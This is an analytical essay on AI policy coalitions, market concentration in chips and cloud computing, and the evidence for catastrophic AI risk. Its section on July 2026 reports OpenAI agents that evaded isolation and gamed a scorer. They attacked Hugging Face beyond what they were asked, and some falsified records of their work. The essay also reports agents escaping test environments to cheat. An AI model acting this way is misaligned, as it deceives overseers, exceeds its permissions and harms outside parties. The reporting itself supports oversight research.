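The broadest attempt at an alliance was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. It came out of a January meeting in New Orleans, and its sponsors launched it in March. Dawn described a coalition of progressives, unions, faith groups and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

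The declaration has 33 principles, many of which address complaints that critics made about the pause letter. It says that AI monopolies "must be avoided", opposes bailouts, and says companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. Developers and deployers would be liable for defects, inadequate safety controls and false claims about what a system can do, and nobody could escape responsibility by blaming the AI. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children. The declaration would also ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

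The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include labour organisations such as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. Among the individual endorsers are Bengio, Russell, Tang, two people who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" and, most surprisingly, Whittaker, who in 2023 called fear of hostile AI a ghost story.

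Her signature doesn't show that she has changed her mind. Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, and the text never mentions extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support a ban on it without giving anything up, and gain allies on monopoly and liability.

Neither AI Now nor DAIR was among the declaration's endorsers in May 2026, though both would probably support almost all of its liability section. But the declaration, like the pause letter, doesn't mention discrimination or the people who label data, and it also omits data centres' use of power and water. Its monopoly clause has less substance than AI Now's proposals, since it neither defines a monopoly nor suggests breaking one up. Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail. Bannon and the teachers'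 union would have to agree on those subjects before anyone could write a bill.

There is little sign so far that the declaration has led to joint policy. It calls for independent oversight and rejects "industry self-regulation", but six months later the White House endorsed self-regulation. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the September accord gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

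The two sides had worked together more successfully before they had a declaration. The sponsors of California's SB 1047 in 2024 included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The bill, which was vetoed, combined safety duties with a plan for publicly owned computing. A milder successor that became law in 2025 kept the computing plan. That summer, unions, child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups all opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Groups that disagree about extinction can easily unite against a measure that would deprive them all of state regulation, but they take much longer to agree on what to build instead.

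### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them. Laboratories can improve their models quickly while hospitals and banks take decades to reorganise around them. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings.

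They think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They argue that people's power comes more from their tools than from raw intelligence, and that AI will be another tool, which people can control with methods engineers already use, such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving a system access only to what its task requires.

*AI as Normal Technology* disagrees with many people who fear catastrophe mainly over nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few approved organisations. It warns that such policies concentrate power and create single points of failure. If every hospital had to use one of three licensed models, a flaw in one could expose a third of the hospitals at once. The follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies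 on one chokepoint and fails once somebody steals or copies a restricted model. Both papers prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society, for example by repairing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Davidson and his co-authors expect far more powerful AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they too think it is dangerous for only a few people to have access to the best models. They would share access among institutions that can monitor one another, which is much more restrictive than letting anyone download a model. Even so, people who disagree completely about superintelligence can agree in opposing a safety policy that limits access to a few trusted firms.

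Slow adoption protects people only from systems that somebody has to adopt. Görgen recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, though neither agency had chosen to use the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that tighter access controls would have prevented this. But OpenAI had more expertise than almost any other company and still didn't apply such controls well enough.

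Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not put probabilities on others. A median forecast can be right and still leave a substantial chance of something much worse, which is what most people who warn of extinction are worried about. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would do great damage if AI turns out to be normal. But resilience might be far too weak if AI does not turn out to be normal.

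AI Now and DAIR share their doubts about superintelligence and their view that people, not technology, decide what happens, but would probably be less happy with resilience as the main policy. Gebru and her co-authors objected in 2023 to leaving the public to adapt, and resilience requires a good deal of adapting. A hospital, for example, would have to pay to defend itself against attacks that criminals carry out with an AI company's product. AI Now would rather make the company prove that the product is safe before selling it.

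## How concentrated the AI industry is

Davidson, Narayanan and Kapoor expect very different things from AI, but they all object, as the AI Now Institute does, to a small group controlling it. Some parts of the industry are already more concentrated than others. Only one company makes the most advanced chip-making machines, while at least 21 have a measurable share of the world's cloud market.

### Machines, factories and chips

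Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits on silicon. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in older kinds of lithography, gave up on the technology years ago. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype, but it had not yet produced any chips that worked, and the Chinese government hoped to have a working chip by 2028.

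TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chip-making revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, as Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reported from the same survey. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including simple ones for cars and washing machines. TSMC's hold on AI chips is tighter, since it makes most of those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. AI chips also need a special fast memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce in quantity.

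Estimates of Nvidia's share of AI chips vary widely. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says it supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts its share of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy calculation, at about 90%. Both may be right, because Google designs its own accelerators and has kept most of them for its own data centres, so they add to the world's computing power but have hardly counted as sales. Nvidia can also charge high prices. According to Huxiu, one of its best accelerators costs about $30,000, and Nvidia's profit margin is 75%, some 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's.

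Nvidia's sales are also concentrated among a few customers. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, and $60.1 billion of that came from hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest data centres, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). Customers that large can design their own chips if they dislike Nvidia's prices, and several are doing so, but a university laboratory has to pay what Nvidia asks.

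### Cloud services and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100.

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists each provider's share, using estimates from the market analysts Synergy Research Group.

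| Provider | Share (%) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2 each | 12 |
| Twelve others | about 1 each | 12 |
| Total | about 90 | 1,358 |

The remaining 10% of the market belongs to smaller providers. If none has more than 1%, they add at most 10 points, so the index is about 1,360. Synergy rounds its shares to whole percentages, which could move the index by roughly 100 points either way.

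The American government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 points, and highly concentrated above that. A score of 1,360, which about seven firms of equal size would produce, counts as moderately concentrated, but would have counted as unconcentrated under the 2010 guidelines. Regulators mostly use the index to judge mergers. A merger raises it by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so if Microsoft and Google merged their cloud businesses, the index would rise by 2 × 19 × 16, or 608 points, and the market would become highly concentrated. In contract chip-making, the three largest firms alone already bring the score to at least 5,300.

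Cloud services have become less concentrated by this measure. Synergy Research Group's *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021) put the three companies' market shares at 33%, 20% and 10% in the third quarter of 2021, and the squares of those shares add up to 1,589. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the shares at 29%, 20% and 13% in the third quarter of 2025, for a sum of 1,410. In 2026 the sum was 1,293.

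But the three companies together had 63% of the market in 2021 and 61% five years later. The index fell mainly because Google caught up with Amazon. That should increase competition among the three, but anyone who worries about depending on them has little reason to feel reassured. The comparison is also approximate, because a footnote to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* mentions that Synergy has changed how it treats Microsoft since 2021. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the three a combined 67% for the second quarter, but the separate shares it lists add up to 63%.

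The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. Seven of the listed providers are Chinese, and an American hospital is unlikely to consider them. Excluding them and recalculating the other shares raises the index to about 1,650. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at British customers alone. In July 2025 it found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of these customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and that Google was a distant third. Two shares of 30% alone contribute 1,800 points to the index. The CMA also found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The index is calculated only from market shares, so it doesn't reflect how easily customers can leave.

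It also treats Anthropic as an independent competitor of Amazon and Google, although Anthropic rents most of its compute from them and both own part of the company. Adding Anthropic's 2% to Amazon's share would raise the index by 104 points. Synergy's figures include ordinary storage and databases as well as AI, but leave out the computing that Google and Meta do for themselves.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

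Figures on chip ownership fill some of that gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, with about three-quarters of that share coming from chips Google designed. Epoch AI bases these estimates on company accounts, analysts and press reports. Most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure.

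OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Both laboratories still use a great deal of compute, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

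Owning compute and using it give different kinds of power. The owner of the machines can raise the rent or decline to renew the lease, but OpenAI decides what to train on the ones it rents. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute is used outside OpenAI and the other frontier laboratories, though the laboratories' share is growing. Google and Meta use a lot of it to choose the advertisements and posts that people see. Compute therefore affects the public today through advertising as well as chatbots.

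The owners are spending heavily to stay ahead. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that could reach $740 billion, against about $410 billion in 2025. *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in (negative free cash flow) and was keeping its plans for 2026 unchanged.

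### Frontier models and their customers

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Few organisations can raise that much money, and the five laboratories that Epoch AI tracks are a fair list of the American ones that have. Some that tried have dropped out. Inflection, one of the seven companies that made promises to the White House in July 2023, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

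The lead changes among the companies that remain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the highest-scoring model at some point since 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November 2026 on the index Epoch AI uses to compare models' abilities.

Sales are concentrated, but companies' shares of them change quickly. OpenAI dominates among the general public, with around a billion users. Among businesses, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of spending on language models fell from about half in 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40% and Google 21%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it has an interest in these numbers, but Synergy's later figures also put Anthropic ahead, with 2% of the cloud market to OpenAI's 1% or so. Menlo's 2025 shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index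 of at least 2,770, well within the highly concentrated range. But OpenAI, the leader in 2023, lost nearly half its share in two years, which rarely happens to a company with a secure monopoly.

### How partnerships tie the layers together

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition regulator, published a report on three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The commission had ordered all five companies to provide documents. By then the three cloud providers had invested more than $20 billion in the two laboratories.

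In return for their investments, the cloud providers received shares in the laboratories or a claim on their future revenue. The deals also gave them rights to be consulted on important decisions and, in some cases, to be a laboratory's exclusive or preferred supplier. The laboratories promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The partners exchanged confidential information, such as how well a cloud provider's own chips ran a laboratory's models.

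FTC staff thought such terms could make it expensive for a laboratory to move to another cloud and leave other developers short of compute and skilled engineers. They also worried that a cloud provider might learn sensitive information about a laboratory whose models compete with its own. They presented these as risks to watch for and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a laboratory, which agrees to spend $3 billion of it on that provider's cloud. The $3 billion returns to the provider, which can report it as new sales. If the service costs $1.5 billion to run, the provider has paid a net $2.5 billion for shares priced at $4 billion. Competing providers never get to bid for the laboratory's business. The provider's market share also rises, so some of the concentration in Synergy's figures may come from cloud providers financing their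 own customers.

These arrangements have since grown. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. The investments cover at most half of that purchase, so the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. If those customers and investors lose interest, the cloud providers will lose both a large buyer and much of the value of their shares in Anthropic.

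Nvidia also supports its customers by promising to rent computing from them. Under a 2025 agreement worth $6.3 billion, it has to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Tunguz counts $102 billion of such cloud and data-centre leases by November 2026, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. A neocloud with a guaranteed tenant can borrow more cheaply and buy more of Nvidia's chips.

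The CMA has also examined these deals. In April 2024 it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and warned that these deals could extend the companies' existing power into AI. But it blocked none of the particular deals it reviewed. It treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger but cleared it. It decided that it had no power to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers, in Amazon's case because Anthropic's British business was too small. In March 2025 it reached a similar decision on Microsoft and OpenAI, concluding that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but that this influence had not since grown into control.

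These decisions are mostly about jurisdiction, although companies sometimes cite them as proof that the partnerships are harmless. The CMA said explicitly that its ruling on Microsoft did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Merger law was designed for one company buying another, and it is poorly suited to cases where a cloud provider is a laboratory's shareholder, computing supplier, distributor and competitor at once but doesn't own more than half of it.

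### Competition from newcomers, cheaper models and China

CoreWeave had almost no cloud business in late 2023. Two years later it was selling more than $1.5 billion of services a quarter and had become one of the ten largest cloud providers, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, which acquired xAI that year, also entered the top ten. These entries show that the cloud market is not closed to newcomers.

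The newcomers may not last, though. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of them would find it very hard to make a profit, and he expects some to merge. Many also depend on Nvidia, and a newcomer that needs the dominant chip company's money is a limited threat to concentration. Nvidia is also becoming choosier. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, now wants neoclouds to come with their own capital and with buildings that already have power. The share of Nvidia's data-centre sales going to customers other than hyperscalers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter, too small a change to prove much.

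Nvidia has more challengers than it used to. According to Huxiu, about 150 companies are working on AI chips. AMD's data-centre sales more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter, compared with about $89 billion for Nvidia at around the same time. Google is a more serious rival because it has begun selling its chips to other companies, and its chip shipments, measured in computing power, doubled in a single quarter of 2026. Smaller chip companies were winning over customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that autumn, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*. Nvidia could plausibly lose much of its market share within a few years. That would barely affect TSMC, because a customer who leaves Nvidia for Google or AMD still needs a chip that TSMC makes with ASML's machines.

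The price of using AI models has collapsed. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. Better techniques explain part of this fall, but competition among model developers must also have been strong, because a monopolist may cut prices when its costs drop but has no reason to pass on nearly all of a 280-fold saving. Customers have benefited much less from competition in hardware, where renting Nvidia's H100 chip cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

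Some of the pressure on model prices comes from Chinese companies that let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Any company with suitable computers can then run the model without paying its developer. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. These models can also do difficult and dangerous things. Bogaart and her colleagues describe a test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

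A downloadable model makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge high prices for ordinary work. It doesn't weaken companies that rent out computers, and may bring them more customers. It also doesn't give Chinese developers equal access to chips. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The laboratories have also become awkward partners for the companies that financed them. Microsoft began listing OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report in 2024. When OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, Microsoft kept about 27% of the company but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but within days it also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It is now designing a chip with Broadcom. Anthropic rents computing power from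 SpaceX, whose xAI develops competing models, and Parekh describes Anthropic as SpaceX's largest customer.

AI Now said in its 2025 report that the main players had hardly changed, and listed OpenAI and Anthropic with their backers in brackets. Grouping the labs with their backers made sense when each lab depended mainly on one or two cloud providers. It is less accurate now that a lab can get several suppliers to compete for its business, though OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on large companies for nearly all their compute. The evidence of competition is strong for models and for sales to users. It is weaker for cloud services, where new companies have entered but three established ones still hold about three-fifths of the market. In chip design, a serious challenge to Nvidia has only begun, and there is hardly any competition in chip-making and lithography.

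### Whether warnings of catastrophe caused the concentration

Most of this concentration is older than the famous warnings about AI risk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 63% of the cloud market in 2021, before ChatGPT, the pause letter or the statement on extinction. ASML's monopoly and TSMC's lead go back further. The AI Now Institute itself traces the industry's preference for ever larger models to about 2012.

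Costs explain most of what has happened since, regardless of what founders believe about extinction or what anyone tells Congress. A laboratory that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute has to rent from a company that owns many data centres. A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and loses money unless it runs almost constantly, which favours a manufacturer with many customers.

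The five largest owners' share of compute rose after the warnings, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. If fear of catastrophe had driven the increase, one would expect the companies that voiced that fear to have spent far more than those that didn't. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, and for years its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, ridiculed such fears. Yet Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, not much less than Microsoft, some of whose executives signed. The five largest owners' share also kept rising through 2025, when the Trump administration had turned against rules based on fear of catastrophe.

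Government policy has had a clearer effect on which countries have the chips. American export controls are one reason China has received so little of the world's compute, but the US introduced the main controls in October 2022, five months before the pause letter.

Fear of catastrophe most plausibly shaped the industry by motivating people to found AI laboratories. It was one motive for starting OpenAI, and the Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI in 2020, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. Both companies needed computing power, and their spending on it enriched the cloud providers. However, Google had already bought DeepMind and was using its own AI chips by 2015. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, it might have faced much less competition in frontier models.

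## Whether catastrophic risk is still speculative

The dominance of a few companies in the AI market doesn't show whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that corporate laboratories were directing regulators towards "imaginary scenarios", and many critics still say something similar. Such critics may doubt that AI will become highly capable, that a capable AI will act against its makers' wishes, or that such behaviour could kill everyone. By December 2026 events had made much of the doubt about capability and behaviour out of date, but the evidence on extinction had changed far less.

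### How capable AI has become

In its 2025 report, the AI Now Institute challenged executives who were promising AGI within a few years. It cited a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. According to AI Now, 76% of them thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84% thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for it.

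The respondents were judging a method, not the limits of what AI might do. Someone who thought AGI needed new ideas could also have expected researchers to find them soon. Companies have since changed the method. They still make models larger, but they also train them to reason at length before answering, so nobody has cleanly tested the prediction. An AI system can also be dangerous because of one ability, such as breaking into computers, without matching people at everything.

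Progress since that survey has been very fast. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. AI systems have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In September OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Millennium Prize problem in fluid dynamics, according to Huxiu. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

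AI models' abilities are still uneven. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, so it still failed on most of them. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it did so this century, and the median answer was 2050. AGI in that sense may be a long way off, although the panel answered before most of the year's mathematical results.

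Branko Marcetic makes a better argument from AI's failures in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He thinks exaggerated claims have encouraged armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready, and have made people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. A system that can prove a theorem can still invent a patient's medical history, but unreliability in a hospital is no longer a reason to doubt that AI can do very difficult things elsewhere.

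### What the OpenAI agents did in July

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, intending to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this.

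The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave an early account in which the agents stole solutions to the test. METR later found that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, so agents given those tasks had no honest way to pass. The agents divided the work among themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described this as sacrificing their own. Agents joined the attack even after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside what OpenAI had asked them to do.

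AI acting against its makers' wishes is therefore hard to dismiss as only a hypothesis. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, like Timnit Gebru, blames AI companies for poor security, saying they failed to apply standard cybersecurity protocols. He may well be right about that, and about who should answer for the damage, but better security would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do.

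However, the agents were trying to pass a test that people had set them, and the investigators did not report that they sought power for its own sake. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". More than 7% of the transcripts he and his colleagues examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but each falsification was a small test that was easy to notice and was meant for the scorer. A false record still misleads anyone who relies on it, whatever the motive, and Stuart Russell's worry about badly chosen goals does not depend on malice either.

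Greenblatt, who works at the safety group Redwood Research, investigated with two METR employees over six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which were so numerous and long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also set the scope, which excluded its safeguards, and could remove confidential information. METR admits that it sometimes considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again when drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. These conditions fall well short of a public inquiry. They are more likely to have hidden OpenAI's failures than to have exaggerated what its agents did, because the company had little reason to make itself look worse.

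July's attack was one of many incidents involving AI agents. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI itself described agents using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. METR's incidents come from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which agreed to take part.

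### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic tried to estimate the danger from its own models in a 186-page report from August 2026. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, the report treats misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons as separate threats. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July.

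In its October 2026 review of that part of the report, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training, so that reassurance won't last if the models become much more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR had made a similar complaint about an earlier report on the risks of automating research, concluding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

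Both sides of the wider dispute can use the October review. A sceptic can point out that an outside evaluator with access to unpublished material did not think the models of July 2026 were likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who fears catastrophe can answer that limited ability is a poor long-term safeguard, because ability, by METR's own measure, doubles in less than four months.

### Why the evidence on extinction is indirect

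Nobody has seen an AI come close to killing everyone, so the case that one might kill everyone has to combine what models can do, how they have behaved, theoretical arguments about more capable systems, and expert opinion.

Some of those opinions come from outside the companies. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This doesn't contradict the survey AI Now used, since a researcher can think today's methods are insufficient for AGI and still fear whatever replaces them. But the Grace survey measures only what researchers believe, and it combines extinction with disempowerment, which many respondents may have thought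 much more likely than extinction.

Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on steps nobody has observed, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes capable enough to threaten humanity, a 40% chance that such an AI acts seriously against people's wishes, a 30% chance that people then fail to stop it, and a 20% chance that their failure ends in extinction. Each figure assumes that the previous steps have happened, so multiplying them gives a total risk of about 2%. Someone shaken by the Hugging Face attack might raise the 40% to 80%, which would double the total to about 4%. Someone who kept the 40% but raised the last two figures to 60% and 50% would get nearly 10%. Evidence from 2026 is mainly about what AI can do and how it behaves, but people who disagree about extinction often disagree about whether humans could regain control and what would happen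 if they couldn't.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that a rogue superintelligence would face many physical limits, giving researchers several points at which to intervene. The July attack partly supports this. The agents worked on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and activity on their main message board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July. But OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was going on, so it did not know it had a reason to switch the computers off. The compromise of OpenAI's own systems also continued after that date.

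Even the most alarming near-term predictions fall short of extinction. According to Franzen, Dario Amodei warned in his September essay that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That would be a disaster for hospitals, banks and power companies, and many people might die. To kill everyone, the AI would also need another means of killing and a way to maintain its own electricity supply afterwards.

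Fears of nuclear war also rested partly on indirect evidence, because nobody had seen one destroy civilisation. But physicists had measured the blast, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did to people. There is no comparable evidence for the final steps of an AI catastrophe. That justifies wide uncertainty, but not treating the probability as zero, particularly as the earlier steps look less hypothetical than they did in 2023.

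### Khlaaf's argument from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, who specialises in systems whose failure can kill people, such as power grids, nuclear plants and weapons, applies a different standard to the dispute. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) take as their model the engineer Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr studied how particular causes lead to harm, estimated how large the harm would be and who would suffer it, and looked for ways to reduce it. He thought a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk, and that the public and its representatives then had to decide how much of it to accept.

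Extinction claims fail this test at almost every stage. Nobody can specify the machine that is supposed to kill everyone, what people will use it for, or which component will fail. Without those details, an engineer can't trace the causes or check whether a safeguard works. A percentage that a researcher posts online isn't a risk assessment, even if it is sincere. Khlaaf and West also accuse AI laboratories and safety groups of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing engineers' terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and discarding their meaning. A company can then test whether a chatbot refuses rude requests and announce that the chatbot is safe. Computer Says Kill's *The AI Safety Circus*, a podcast episode with Khlaaf, dismisses many such benchmarks as shams.

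Khlaaf and West also argue that AI companies use an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify putting unreliable models into military systems quickly, with weaker standards than nuclear engineers kept during the Cold War. On this view, people who warn about a future catastrophe are helping to create the conditions for an ordinary one. In a statement from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said such deployment put life-or-death decisions in the hands of people "with little public accountability".

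This is the best form of the charge that extinction is speculative, because it includes a description of what evidence would be better. Companies would have to provide much more than they do now to meet that standard. METR's criticism that Anthropic had not shown its methods could detect the danger it was ruling out is close to what a safety engineer would say.

But the standard doesn't support dismissing the danger. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more than about 100 deaths a year per million, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade comes to about 1% a year, or 10,000 expected deaths a year per million people, which is a hundred times Starr's limit. To meet the limit, the annual chance of extinction would have to be below 1 in 10,000, even if AI killed no one in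 any other way. Khlaaf could fairly reply that no analysis supports Hubinger's number, but none supports the claim that the true number is below 1 in 10,000 either, and engineers don't approve a reactor just because its critics can't calculate exactly how it might melt down.

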